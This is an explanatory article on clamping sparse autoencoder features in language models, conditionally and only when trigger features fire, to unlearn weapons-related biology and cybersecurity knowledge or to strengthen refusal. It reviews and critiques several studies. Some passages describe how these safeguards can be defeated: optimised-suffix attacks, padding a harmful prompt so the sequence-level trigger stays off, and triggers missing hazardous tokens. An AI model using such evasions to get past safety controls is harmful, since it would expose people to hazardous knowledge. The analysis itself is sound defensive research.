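# Using sparse autoencoder features to decide when to clamp a language model's activations

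## Sparse autoencoder features, clamping and conditions

Conditional clamping changes a language model's behavior while it runs, without retraining it. It uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network trained to represent the model's internal activations as a sum of many features, each active on only a small share of text. Researchers pick a few features that seem to track something they care about, such as weapons biology. When those features become active, the method overwrites the value of some feature, and otherwise it leaves the model alone. Some researchers aim to make the model refuse harmful requests more reliably. Others aim for unlearning, which means making the model unable to use chosen knowledge while keeping its other abilities intact.

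Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, built a system with all of these parts. They used Google's two-billion-parameter model gemma-2-2b and an SAE with about 16,000 features. By comparing texts on bioweapons with texts on harmless biology, they picked ten features that fire often on the dangerous texts and almost never on the harmless ones. A feature fires on a token (a word or piece of a word) when its activation there is above zero or a stated threshold. If a prompt asks how to modify a dangerous pathogen and one of the ten features rises above 0.05 on some token, the system sets an eleventh feature to −500, whatever its activation was. An automatic labelling tool had tied this eleventh feature to refusal. On a prompt about the French Revolution, the ten features should not fire, so the system should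 make no edit. The ten are called trigger features because their firing decides whether an edit happens, and the eleventh is the target feature.

Studies in this area often use two multiple-choice tests. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) has 3,668 questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge, and MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) tests general knowledge in subjects from history to computer science. Both offer four options, so guessing earns about 25%. Successful unlearning lowers the WMDP score towards that level and leaves the MMLU score unchanged. The clamp of Khoriaty and colleagues reduced accuracy on the biology part of WMDP from 58.6% to 27.2%, and accuracy on their MMLU subjects fell from 57.1% to 53.5%. The refusal label is somewhat doubtful, though, because a value of −500 pushes the activation away from the refusal feature's direction, and the edited model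 produced gibberish and no refusals when the team attacked it with optimised suffixes.

### The residual stream and the autoencoder

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, passes text through a stack of layers. For each token, it carries a vector called the residual stream from layer to layer, and every layer reads that vector and adds to it. Here, h denotes this vector at one chosen layer. The SAE takes h as input, and a clamp edits it.

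In a language model of this kind, information flows only forward through the text. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, illustrate this with two sentences, "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The model has the same activation h at the token "bar" in both, because the words that distinguish the two meanings come later. A trigger that checks one token at a time can therefore react to a harmful request only once the words that make it harmful have appeared.

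Single entries of h rarely stand for one thing. The usual explanation is superposition: the model stores more concepts than h has entries, as directions that overlap a little. An SAE tries to recover those directions as a large dictionary. Its encoder computes an activation for every feature:

f(h) = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

Row j of the matrix W_enc turns h into a score for feature j, b_enc adds a constant to each score, and the function σ sets most of the scores to zero. The decoder then rebuilds h from the few features that remain:

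h = Σ_j f_j(h) v_j + b + ε(h)

Here v_j is the decoder direction of feature j, b is a constant vector, and ε(h) is the error, the part of h that the SAE fails to reproduce. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, give v_j a length of one. Training uses no labels and minimises the squared length of the error plus a penalty of λ times the number of active features. Jørgensen and Hansen therefore treat an SAE as a large set of linear probes (simple classifiers on activations) that nobody has labelled yet. They also point out that the encoder detects while the decoder generates, and that the encoder's weights may not represent the concept cleanly. Each feature therefore has separate vectors for detecting a concept and for changing it.

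Dictionary sizes vary widely. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 24,576 features on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. That is eight times the number of entries in h, and at most 32 features are active on any token. Templeton and colleagues (2026, first posted online in 2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on a middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They found features that respond both to concrete instances of a concept and to abstract discussion of it.

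The choice of σ matters for anyone who wants to use a feature as an alarm. The older choice, ReLU, keeps positive scores and sets negative ones to zero. Suppose a feature for viruses scores 4 on a virology text and 0.3 on a recipe. ReLU lets it fire on both. Lowering the constant in b_enc by 0.5 silences it on the recipe, but now the virology text gets 3.5 instead of 4, and the reconstruction suffers. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, solved this with the JumpReLU function:

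JumpReLU_θ(z) = z if z is above θ, and 0 otherwise

Each feature has its own positive threshold θ_j. If the score exceeds θ_j, the feature's activation equals the score, and otherwise it is 0. With a threshold of 0.5, the recipe gives 0 and the virology text gives the full 4. Training sets θ_j to balance reconstruction against sparsity, not to detect dangerous prompts, so a firing rule may well need a separate threshold.

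O'Brien and colleagues used a TopK SAE, which keeps only the k highest feature scores on each token, with k = 32. Whether a feature fires therefore depends on the other features' scores as well as its own, so a feature with a fairly high score does not fire if 32 others score higher.

### The clamp

To clamp a feature is to set its activation to a fixed value c, whatever the encoder computed. To ablate it is to clamp it to zero. Let S be the set of target features. Replacing f_j(h) by c for each of them, and leaving every other feature alone, changes the reconstruction to

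Σ_{j not in S} f_j(h) v_j + Σ_{j in S} c v_j + b

Now add the error ε(h) back. The features outside S, the constant b and the error together equal h minus the contribution of the target features, which is h − Σ_{j in S} f_j(h) v_j. The edited vector is therefore

h' = h + Σ_{j in S} (c − f_j(h)) v_j

The error drops out of the calculation, and whatever the SAE failed to capture passes through unchanged. Jørgensen and Hansen use this method. O'Brien and colleagues treat the error as optional in their formal description but include it in their experiments. Without the error, the model receives the SAE's imperfect copy of h on every token, even on prompts where no trigger fires, and no condition on the clamp can prevent this.

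The formula also takes little compute. In a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, σ acts on each feature separately, so computing f_j takes only row j of W_enc, one entry of b_enc and one threshold. A system that monitors ten features and edits an eleventh needs eleven encoder rows and one decoder direction out of the 16,000. A TopK SAE saves less, because the encoder has to score every feature to find the k largest.

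As a toy example, let h = (3, 1) and suppose the autoencoder has two features. Feature 1, the trigger, has encoder row (1, 0) and decoder direction (1, 0). Feature 2, the target, has encoder row (0, 1) and decoder direction (0.6, 0.8). Both have an encoder constant of −0.5 and a threshold of 1, and b is (0.2, 0.5). Feature 1's score is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, so it fires with activation 2.5. Feature 2's score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is below its threshold, so its activation is 0. The reconstruction is 2.5 × (1, 0) + (0.2, 0.5) = (2.7, 0.5), and the error is (0.3, 0.5).

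Clamping feature 2 to 5 gives h' = (3, 1) + (5 − 0) × (0.6, 0.8) = (6, 5). Editing the reconstruction gives the same result, since (2.7, 0.5) + (3, 4) = (5.7, 4.5), and adding the error (0.3, 0.5) yields (6, 5).

If the encoder now read the edited vector, it would give 4.5 for feature 2, not 5. It would also give 5.5 for feature 1, up from 2.5, although feature 1 was not clamped. Because the feature directions overlap, setting a feature's coefficient in the sum does not guarantee that the encoder will later give the same value. Anyone who runs a trigger downstream of an edit, or a second time on the same vector, needs to account for this.

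### When the clamp applies

Methods that share this formula can still behave very differently, depending on which tokens receive the edit.

An always-on clamp edits every token of every prompt. In the toy case, a token with h = (1, 1) activates neither feature, but an always-on clamp of feature 2 to 5 still changes h to (4, 5). When O'Brien and colleagues clamped a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini to 12 this way, refusals of unsafe prompts on the WildGuard test rose from 58.3% to 96.0%, but refusals of safe prompts also rose, from 6.0% to 68.4%. The researchers note that steering is unnecessary when the prompt is safe, and suggest steering only when something, such as an existing prompt classifier, indicates a need.

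A self-gated clamp edits a feature only on tokens where that feature fires. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) used this rule for unlearning in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*. They set a selected biology feature to a negative value when it was above zero, and otherwise left it at zero. These features rarely fire on a recipe, so the model runs mostly unchanged.

Ablation needs no such gate. In an online discussion of a system that used SAE features to stop a code-writing model from producing regular expressions, one participant attributed the mild side effects to the steering being conditional, since nothing happens when the feature is silent. Another asked whether every clamp to zero is conditional in the same sense. It is, because with c = 0 the edit is −f_j(h) v_j, which is zero when the feature is silent and small when it barely fires. An always-on ablation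 and a self-gated ablation are therefore the same operation. For any other value of c, always-on and self-gated clamps differ, because the always-on clamp adds the full c v_j on a silent token.

Ablating a feature, or clamping it to zero, can be too weak an edit to change a model's answer. Farrell and colleagues tested a feature in gemma-2b-it that fires on text about evolution and natural selection, using a question that the model answered correctly. Clamping the feature to zero left the probability of the right answer above 0.99. The model settled firmly on a wrong option only when the clamp value was around −18 to −20. With a clamp that strong, the size of the edit jumps at the firing threshold. A token where the feature is at zero gets no edit, while a token where it is at 0.1 gets an edit of more than 18 units. The encoder's accuracy as a detector therefore matters a great deal, though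 it hardly matters when ablating a weak feature.

A token-level trigger with a different target checks one feature and clamps another. The system of Khoriaty and colleagues works this way. In the toy case, if feature 1 determines whether feature 2 is clamped to 5, the token (3, 1) moves to (6, 5) and the token (1, 1) stays where it is. The gate is necessary here even for modest values of c, because the edit is meant to write a nonzero value into an inactive feature. The target is often inactive on the tokens where the designer wants it to be high.

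A sequence-level trigger makes one decision for a whole prompt. Muhamed and colleagues count the tokens on which at least one selected feature is active and divide by the length of the prompt:

ρ(x) = (tokens with at least one selected feature active) / (all tokens in x)

If ρ(x) exceeds a threshold τ, they clamp the selected features to a large negative value on every token. Otherwise they change nothing. As in a self-gated clamp, the trigger features are also the target features, yet the two rules can disagree on most tokens. Suppose τ is 0.2 and the selected features fire on 14 tokens of a 40-token question. The ratio is 0.35, so the sequence-level rule edits all 40 tokens, while a self-gated clamp edits only the 14 where the features fire. If a mention of smallpox in a 40-token history question makes the features fire on two tokens, the ratio is 0.05 and the sequence-level rule does nothing,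 but a self-gated clamp still edits those two tokens. The transformer computes h for all the tokens of a prompt at one layer before it starts on the next, so the sequence-level rule can compute ρ(x) over the whole prompt and apply the clamp in a single pass.

Any gate can fail by firing on an input it should leave alone (a false trigger) or by not firing on an input it should catch (a miss). A token-level rule makes these mistakes one token at a time, so a stray firing causes a single unwanted edit. A sequence-level rule tolerates a few stray firings, but its mistakes affect the entire prompt.

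*REINS* (2026), a method for strengthening refusal, mixes the forms. It sets features linked with the harmful continuation to zero. Separately, it adds fixed values to refusal features at a set number of initial positions. The ablation needs no separate gate, for the reason given above. The addition lacks that protection, and the position limit restricts only how long it lasts, not which prompts receive it.

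The gate can also use a dense direction, a single vector in activation space that researchers compute from labelled or contrasting examples. A dense condition compares h with this vector and allows the edit when the score passes a threshold. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* uses this kind of condition to support rules such as refusing only when the input concerns hate speech or adult content.

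## Choosing the features that act as triggers

A conditional clamp usually monitors between one and fifty of an SAE's thousands of features. Some researchers choose these features by counting how often each one fires on unwanted text and on harmless text. Some compare the features' squared activations on the same texts. Others search the written labels that automatic tools attach to features, which requires no sample texts but makes the method depend on the accuracy of the labels.

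### Counting how often a feature fires

Farrell and colleagues introduced the counting approach to unlearning. They ran the model over a "forget" set of bioweapons-related texts and a "retain" set of Wikipedia text, and computed the share of tokens on which each feature fires in each set. They threw out every feature that fires on more than a fixed share of the retain tokens, for example 1%, sorted the remaining features by their share on the forget set, and took the top N. Because their clamp is self-gated, the selected features are both the triggers and the targets.

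They began with a single feature, number 9163, the evolution feature from the earlier clamping example. It comes from an SAE they had trained on web pages and attached to layer 9 of 18 in gemma-2b-it, and it also fires on text about mutations, fitness and adaptation. Its highest activation on 176,000 tokens of WMDP biology questions was 10.88, compared with 2.6 on the same amount of ordinary web text. The test question asks what follows from the finding that captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats living close to people. The right answer is that human activity exerts selective pressure, and the feature fires mainly on the words of that answer.

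Ablation did not change this answer, and a clamp of −5 did little more. The model's prediction loss on 50,000 tokens of web text barely rose for clamps up to around −20, the strength that reversed the answer. Stronger clamps raised the loss by several orders of magnitude, although it stayed low in absolute terms, and scores on unrelated MMLU subjects held until −30. When the team shuffled the four options into all 24 possible orders, the clamped model answered incorrectly on 19 of them, while random guessing would fail on about 18. For other features and questions, the number of incorrect answers ranged from 2 to 24.

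Any large change to a model's activations might make it fail a question, so Farrell and colleagues also clamped randomly chosen features that fire on the bat question. Some had no effect, and others removed the right answer but caused large side effects. Only the biology-related features removed the right answer with little other damage. This is a sensible control, but it covers one question, and they describe the results without counts.

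Clamping several features at once gave less encouraging results. On gemma-2-2b-it, the team tried 10, 20 and 50 features, and 10 added the least loss on web text. They compared the clamp with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes the model's weights to distort its activations on hazardous text while preserving them on Wikipedia text. The two methods reached similar levels of unlearning. The clamp added less loss on web text but hurt performance more on unrelated multiple-choice questions.

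Farrell and colleagues also tested whether the trigger and the target need to be the same feature. They kept the selected features as triggers, but whenever one fired they clamped a random feature instead. On gemma-2-2b-it, this substantially reduced unlearning and increased the added loss. On gemma-2b-it, the random targets unlearned just as well. So in one of the two models, a good detector and any large change to the activations were enough, and nobody can tell from the selection scores alone whether this is true of a given model.

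They also tried selecting features using the test questions themselves. For each question, they estimated how much each feature contributes to the gap between the model's score for the right option and its average score for the wrong ones, using the gradient along the feature's decoder direction multiplied by its activation. They clamped the top 20 features per question to −20 to see which changed the answer, then dropped features that hurt unrelated questions. On gemma-2b-it, this did slightly better than counting at avoiding side effects. However, it can overfit to the multiple-choice format. Gemma-2b-it answered 172 biology questions correctly in every ordering of the options, and it still did so for 39 of them without seeing the question. A feature picked for its effect on those 39 may have more to do with how test writers phrase right answers than with biology.

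### Biology and dangerous biology

Feature 9163 has its top activations on the bioweapons test, but it would also fire on a school essay about finches, because evolution and adaptation are ordinary biology. The counting method has no step that would remove such a feature. Suppose 3% of the tokens in the Wikipedia retain set come from biology articles, and a feature fires on 30% of those tokens and nowhere else. It would pass a 1% filter because it fires on only 0.9% of the retain set, but it would still interfere with nearly every biology prompt a student types.

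The usual tests for side effects make a trigger for all of biology look just as selective as one for weapons biology, because they leave out the subject closest to the hazard. Farrell and colleagues measured side effects on high-school US history, geography, college computer science and human aging, chosen because they are unrelated to biology. Muhamed and colleagues used the same four subjects for their biology experiments, and replaced computer science with biology for their cybersecurity experiments.

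One remedy is to change the retain set, as Khoriaty and colleagues did by using harmless biology texts. A feature for general biology then fires on both sets and is excluded. This leaves fewer candidates, and it works only if the SAE has features that separate the two kinds of text. A 16,000-feature dictionary trained on general text is unlikely to have many features that distinguish growing a vaccine strain from growing a weapon. False triggers on neighbouring subjects probably depend more on the choice of retain set than on the formula used to rank features.

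### Scoring by squared activation

Counting treats a feature that barely fires the same as one that fires strongly. The method of Muhamed and colleagues, Dynamic SAE Guardrails (DSG), uses the strength as well. For each feature j it computes

forget_score(j) = mean of f_j(h)² over all forget tokens

retain_score(j) = mean of f_j(h)² over all retain tokens

ratio(j) = forget_score(j) / max(retain_score(j), ε)

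where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The next step keeps the features whose ratio is at or above a chosen percentile. With the 95th percentile, about 800 of 16,000 features survive. DSG then sorts the survivors by forget_score and keeps the top few, 20 in the best biology setting. The sort is needed because a feature that fires once on the forget set and never on the retain set has an enormous ratio and is useless as a trigger.

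In an invented example where the two rankings differ, feature A fires on 10% of forget tokens and 0.5% of retain tokens, always with activation 1. Feature B fires on 2% of forget tokens with activation 10, and on 1.5% of retain tokens with activation 0.5.

| | Share of forget tokens | Share of retain tokens | forget_score | retain_score | ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 10% | 0.5% | 0.1 | 0.005 | 20 |
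| Feature B | 2% | 1.5% | 2 | 0.00375 | about 533 |

Counting with a 1% filter keeps A and discards B, while DSG scores B much higher than A. But DSG's firing rule, which the next section covers, counts a token if any selected feature is even slightly above zero. B's faint activations on harmless text therefore count in full toward the decision to clamp, even though they hardly affect B's score.

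Muhamed and colleagues justify the squares with two theorems about Fisher information, a measure of how precisely data determine a parameter. In the first, they hold the encoder fixed and suppose that h equals the SAE's reconstruction plus Gaussian noise of constant variance s² in each of its d entries. The Fisher information about the decoder weights of feature j, summed over those weights, is then

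(d / s²) × mean of f_j(h)²

The factor d/s² is the same for every feature, so squared activation and Fisher information rank features identically. But this Fisher information is about the SAE's weights and does not yet involve the language model's answers.

The second theorem makes that connection, with stronger assumptions. It supposes that when someone sets feature j to a value a, the model's output is Gaussian with mean b_j(x) + a u_j. Here b_j(x) depends on the prompt x, and u_j, the effect of one unit of the feature, is the same in every context and in both datasets. The average change in the output distribution from ablating the feature is then

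(|u_j|² / 2s²) × mean of f_j(h)²

with s² now the variance of the output. Muhamed and colleagues are open about the limits of this. Since u_j differs between features, a larger squared activation does not imply a larger influence when comparing two features. For a single feature u_j cancels out of the ratio of forget to retain influence, which gives the percentile cut some support. The final sort by forget_score compares different features, so the theorem does not support it.

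The larger problem is that DSG clamps its features instead of ablating them. It sets them to −c, with c = 500 in the best setting, so under the same model the influence depends on (f_j + c)² instead of f_j². That is 255,025 for an activation of 5 and 250,000 for a silent feature, a difference of 2%. The predicted influence is therefore nearly the same on dangerous and harmless text for every feature, and the ratio no longer measures influence. A linear response is also doubtful over such a range, given that feature 9163 did almost nothing at −5 and reversed an answer at −20. The squared-activation score makes more sense as a way to find features that distinguish the two datasets, which is what a trigger has to do.

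The experiments modestly favour selecting features by squared scores. Muhamed and colleagues used their selection in the self-gated clamp of Farrell and colleagues and compared it with the original selection at equal clamp strengths, from 10 to 500, with 20 and 30 features. WMDP biology accuracy was 8% lower on average with the squared scores, and MMLU accuracy was comparable. Because the selected features both triggered the clamp and were clamped, the comparison doesn't show whether they were better at detecting hazardous text or better features to clamp. The score also needs fairly little text. The full DSG method kept WMDP accuracy under 40% with a fifth of the forget and retain data.

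### Choosing by label alone

Features can be chosen by their labels, without using datasets. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features, gives each feature a short machine-written description. Muhamed and colleagues searched it for "Biology" and "Cybersecurity", took the top 20 features for each word, and used them in DSG with a clamp of −500. They report that DSG with these features beat both RMU and Farrell and colleagues' clamp on the two WMDP subsets.

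The researchers call this result zero-shot, meaning that it uses no data from the domain, but that is a bit generous. DSG normally uses the retain set to choose its threshold τ, the share of tokens that must activate a selected feature. Without a retain set, the researchers tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9 and reported the best, which was 0.6 for biology and 0.2 for cybersecurity. Someone with only the labels could not have known to set the threshold three times as high for biology as for cybersecurity.

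The feature labels are broad. The biology list includes "Scientific terms and concepts related to biology" and "Terms related to biological processes and laboratory techniques", and none of its 20 labels mentions weapons, toxins or outbreaks. A threshold of 0.6 requires one of these features to be active on more than 60% of the tokens, so the rule probably responds to how dense the biological jargon is. The cybersecurity list is even broader, with features for national security and government positions, technology across various sectors, and secure web connections together with "cryptocurrency surplus". The damage test left out biology for the first list and computer science for the second, so it could not show how often these features would interfere with a biology student or a network administrator.

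### Whether readable labels find useful features

A label search also assumes that features with clear descriptions are the useful ones. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a similar assumption for steering, which means pushing a model's output towards a concept. They trained 90 SAEs on three models, covering five architectures and six levels of sparsity, and scored each SAE on interpretability and steering. To score interpretability, they had a language model write a description of a feature from examples and then use it to predict which held-out texts activate the feature. To score steering, they amplified features and had a language model rate the output for presence of the concept, instruction following and fluency.

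The rankings of SAEs by interpretability and by steering performance agreed weakly, with a Kendall's rank coefficient of about 0.30, where 1 means the rankings order every pair the same way and 0 means they agree on half the pairs. The more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering in roughly 65% of pairs. The link was strongest for the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and disappeared for those with hundreds of active features per token.

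Wang and colleagues then kept only the features that, when amplified, most changed the model's confidence in its next token. Steering improved by about 52% on average over the best earlier selection method. The correlation between interpretability and this improvement was −0.07, with a confidence interval that includes zero, and they conclude that interpretability stops mattering among the most effective features. But this correlation uses the percentage gain from selection, not the final steering score. An SAE that already steered well has less room to gain, so the near-zero correlation is weaker evidence for their conclusion than it appears.

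The study's results are more encouraging for triggers than its headline suggests. The steering score depends mainly on the decoder direction, which a trigger does not use, so a feature that steers badly can still be a good trigger. The interpretability score measures whether someone who reads a feature's label can predict when the feature fires, which is what a person choosing triggers by label needs. But the scores are averages over many features in each SAE and don't show how good any particular feature is. The benchmark also draws its texts from the web, where near misses such as vaccine manufacturing are rare, so a label can score well and still be a poor guide in the cases that cause false triggers.

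Jørgensen and Hansen (May 2026) instead assigned labels by testing features as detectors. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each post with its topics. For each feature, they computed the share of a post's tokens on which it fires and predicted that a tag applies when that share exceeds a threshold. This share is the ratio ρ(x) from DSG with a single feature in the set. They scored each feature-tag pair with F1, which is high only when the feature has few false triggers and few misses, and kept the best threshold between 0.05 and 0.95.

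Plain F1 depends on how common a tag is, so they corrected it to a fixed assumed rate of one post in a thousand. Let H be the share of tagged posts that the feature catches and A the share of untagged posts on which it gives a false alarm. The corrected score is

2H / (2H + 999A + (1 − H))

A feature that catches 80% of tagged posts with no false alarms scores 0.89. If it also fires on 0.1% of untagged posts, the score falls to 0.57, and at 1% it falls to 0.14. The pipeline improved greatly when the assumed rate of tagged posts was low. A low assumed rate might also suit safety triggers, since harmful prompts are rare and even a small false-alarm rate can produce more false triggers than true ones.

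One study tested its chosen features by steering gemma-2-9b-it on the AxBench benchmark. Features from several forums steered the model about as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but less well than prompting. The study's pipeline also filters features by their direct effect on the output, and removing that filter reduced steering performance only slightly. Features chosen because they detect a topic therefore often push the model towards it too. If that holds for hazardous topics, a self-gated clamp loses little by using the same feature as both trigger and target. But the topics were things like baseball and dinosaurs, the published results are steering ratings rather than detection rates, and the same pipeline failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B with a different set of SAEs.

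### When a trigger misses what its label covers

A feature with a correct label can still fail to fire on some of the tokens the label describes. Training rewards the SAE for using few features per token, and this produces feature absorption. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024), a suite of tests for SAEs, illustrates it with one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Every occurrence of "short" starts with S, so the SAE can use one feature instead of two by adding the starts-with-S direction to the decoder direction of the "short" feature. The general feature then doesn't fire on "short". It may fire on 95% of words that start with S and miss an arbitrary 5%.

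The same could happen to a trigger. Suppose h for the token "smallpox" contains a virus direction v and a smallpox direction s. An SAE can reconstruct it equally well with two features, v and s, at a sparsity penalty of 2λ, or with a single smallpox feature whose decoder direction is proportional to v + s, at a penalty of λ. Training therefore favors the single feature. The virus feature, labeled "viruses", then fires on influenza, measles and most other viruses, but not on smallpox. Absorption occurs wherever one concept implies another, and hazard categories contain many such pairs.

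Feature splitting is a related problem, in which several features each cover only part of the concept. An SAE might have separate features for viral genetics, transmission and laboratory culture. A trigger on one of them misses prompts that activate only the others.

SAEBench measures feature splitting and absorption on the task of identifying a word's first letter. It trains a linear classifier on the residual stream, whose predictions it treats as ground truth. To measure splitting, it finds the SAE feature that best predicts the letter, then adds features as long as each raises F1 by more than 0.03, and counts the added features as splits. To measure absorption, it takes words that the classifier gets right and the chosen features miss, and checks whether another feature that points partly in the classifier's direction accounts for at least 40% of the classifier's signal. This method works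 only because the classifier, a dense direction, still detects the letter where the features fail.

In most architectures, absorption gets worse as the dictionary grows, but larger dictionaries are also the most likely to contain a feature specific to dangerous biology. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries of increasing size, had the least absorption at 65,000 features in the 2025 version of the benchmark, though they reconstructed activations slightly less accurately. The benchmark's absorption rates come from a first-letter task with clear right answers, so they are not estimates of how often a trigger would miss hazardous prompts.

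Watching several features helps with splitting if the selection texts cover every part of the topic. Absorption is harder to fix this way. Ranking features by activation counts or squared activations can pick up the smallpox feature only if the forget set mentions smallpox often enough, and a search for "Biology" that returns 20 general features will probably leave it out. Muhamed and colleagues found that using 10 features sometimes led to too little unlearning, while using 30 began to hurt performance on the retain set at strong clamps.

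## Deciding when a trigger has fired

A token-level rule reacts as soon as one trigger feature is active, so its mistakes pile up with length. Suppose the trigger set fires by chance on a share q of harmless tokens, independently from token to token. A harmless text of T tokens then sets off the rule at least once with probability

1 − (1 − q)^T

If a trigger set fires on 0.1% of harmless tokens, and firings are independent across tokens, it will fire at least once in about 4% of harmless 40-token questions, 39% of 500-token texts and 86% of 2,000-token texts. Features that pass the usual selection filters can fire much more often. A feature just under Farrell and colleagues' 1% limit would fire in 99% of harmless 500-token texts. To keep that share to 5%, the whole trigger set would have to fire on no more than about one harmless token in 10,000.

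Real firings cluster in passages on related subjects instead of occurring independently, so fewer texts contain one for a given q, and 39% is probably too high. The rule is still more likely to go wrong on longer texts.

The harm from a false trigger depends on the edit that follows. A self-gated clamp changes only the tokens where the feature fires, so at q = 0.1% it wrongly edits an average of 0.5 tokens in a 500-token text. With a clamp of −500, even one edited token may matter, because attention can carry its effect to later tokens. A system that switches on refusal for the rest of the reply after a single firing does more harm, because it wrongly refuses the 39% of texts that contain at least one false firing.

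### A rule for the whole prompt

DSG, the method of Muhamed and colleagues, requires a certain density of firings, measured by ρ(x), the share of tokens on which any selected feature fires. For example, a model might split the invented prompt "How does smallpox virus spread between unvaccinated people?" into ten tokens, counting "un", "vaccinated" and the question mark separately. If selected features fire only on "smallpox", "virus" and "vaccinated", then ρ(x) = 3/10 = 0.3.

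DSG sets the threshold τ using a retain set of harmless text, which is Wikipedia text in the hazardous-knowledge experiments. It computes ρ for every text in the set and sets τ at a chosen percentile, usually the 95th. With 200 texts, ten would have a ρ above τ. If τ is 0.2, the smallpox question triggers the clamp, even though a public health website would answer it. The clamp then sets all the selected features to −500 on all ten tokens, including "How" and the question mark, where none of them was active.

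A count of firing tokens is simpler than a share, but it grows with the length of the text. Muhamed and colleagues compared the two using total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. A good statistic should have similar distributions on Wikipedia text and MMLU questions, since both are harmless, and different distributions on Wikipedia text and WMDP biology questions.

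| | Wikipedia text against MMLU (lower is better) | Wikipedia text against WMDP biology (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens, ρ | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Raw count of tokens | 0.88 | 0.41 |

The share does clearly better in both comparisons. A distance of 0.38 between two harmless sources is still large, because it allows their trigger rates to differ by up to 38 percentage points. A threshold that fires on 5% of Wikipedia passages could in principle fire on 43% of MMLU questions. The results below suggest that the real rate is far lower, but the percentile alone does not guarantee any particular trigger rate on text unlike the calibration set.

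Prompt length still affects ρ after dividing by length. If each token fires independently with probability p, the variance of ρ is p(1 − p)/T, so ρ is noisier for short prompts. With p at 5% and τ at 0.15, a harmless ten-token prompt triggers whenever two or more tokens fire, which happens about 9% of the time. A 500-token prompt with the same p almost never triggers.

A threshold on ρ, the fraction of tokens on which the features fire, can miss a dangerous question in a long prompt. Suppose the features fire on 20 tokens of a dangerous 40-token question, so that ρ is 0.5. If the question follows 1,000 tokens of harmless text with a 2% firing rate, ρ falls to 40/1,040, or about 0.04, and the clamp stays off. An attacker can exploit this by adding padding. A token-level rule would still trigger on the 20 tokens, but it is also more likely to trigger falsely on long harmless text. Computing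 ρ over a sliding window would limit the dilution, but each window would be another chance for a false trigger.

### What the optimality claim assumes

Muhamed and colleagues support the rule with the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result about the best test for choosing between two hypotheses. Let p_F(x) and p_R(x) be the probabilities of a text x under the forget and retain distributions. Their theorem supposes that

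p_F(x) / p_R(x) = g(ρ(x))

for some function g that never decreases. If a threshold has a false-trigger rate of exactly α, then no other test with a false-trigger rate of α or less catches more forget texts.

The argument depends almost entirely on the assumption that ρ contains everything in the text that bears on the choice, so that length, word order, activation strength and the identity of the firing features add no information. This assumption fails even in a simple model where tokens fire independently, with probability 0.3 in dangerous text and 0.05 in harmless text. At ρ = 0.2, the likelihood ratio is 6² × (0.7/0.95)⁸, or about 3, for a ten-token prompt and about 90,000 for a 100-token prompt. Both prompts get the same decision because they have the same ρ, although the first is weak evidence of danger and the second is overwhelming evidence. If all texts had the same length, the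 assumption would hold in this model, since the ratio would then depend only on ρ and rise with it.

The lemma also ranks tests but gives no measure of how good the best one is. Muhamed and colleagues note that ρ takes only a limited set of values on short texts, so achieving an exact rate α may require random choices at the boundary. They add that a percentile measured on retain texts only estimates the true rate.

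A further theorem compares DSG with a self-gated clamp on the same features. If some retain texts but no forget texts have a ρ above zero and at or below τ, DSG touches fewer retain texts and just as many forget texts. Without that separation, according to the proof, DSG can also miss forget texts. In the theorem, a text counts as touched whether the clamp changes one token or all of them. DSG edits every token of a triggered prompt, so it may touch fewer texts without editing fewer tokens.

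### How DSG performed

The main experiments used gemma-2-2b-it and a 16,000-feature SAE at layer 3, with an average of about 142 features active per token. The test included only questions that the unmodified model answered correctly in every ordering of the options, so the unmodified model scores 100%.

| | WMDP biology accuracy | WMDP cybersecurity accuracy | MMLU accuracy in the biology test |
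|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Self-gated clamp (Farrell and colleagues) | 59.22% | 52.73% | 99.03% |
| RMU (fine-tuning) | 50.00% | 88.00% | 99.47% |
| DSG | 29.64% | 26.74% | 99.34% |

For each method, Muhamed and colleagues reported the setting with the lowest WMDP accuracy among those that kept MMLU accuracy at 99% or more. Choosing settings by their test scores makes every method look better than it should. The listed values combine into 48 settings for DSG, 150 for the self-gated clamp and at least 280 for RMU, so DSG did not get the largest search. The MMLU scores barely distinguish the methods, because the set has 305 questions and DSG's loss is about two of them.

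If the model guesses on questions that trigger the clamp, scoring 25%, and still scores 100% on the rest, then its WMDP biology score of 29.64% implies that the rule fired on roughly 94% of the dangerous questions. Under the same assumption, its MMLU score implies that the rule fired on about 1% of the harmless ones. The 1% comes from the four unrelated MMLU subjects, where biology vocabulary is fairly rare.

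Muhamed and colleagues also compared DSG with a self-gated clamp on the same selected features. At strengths above 100, the self-gated clamp removed the hazardous knowledge but lowered MMLU accuracy. With DSG's sequence-level rule, MMLU accuracy stayed above 99% and WMDP accuracy was as low or lower. Most of the drop in WMDP accuracy occurred by a clamp strength of 25, and with 10 or 20 features the results hardly changed between 100 and 500. The gate therefore seems to protect MMLU accuracy. However, the comparison changes two things, because DSG skips most harmless prompts and also edits every token in the prompts it doesn't skip. Using the sequence-level gate but clamping only the firing tokens would show how much the extra edits contribute to the unlearning.

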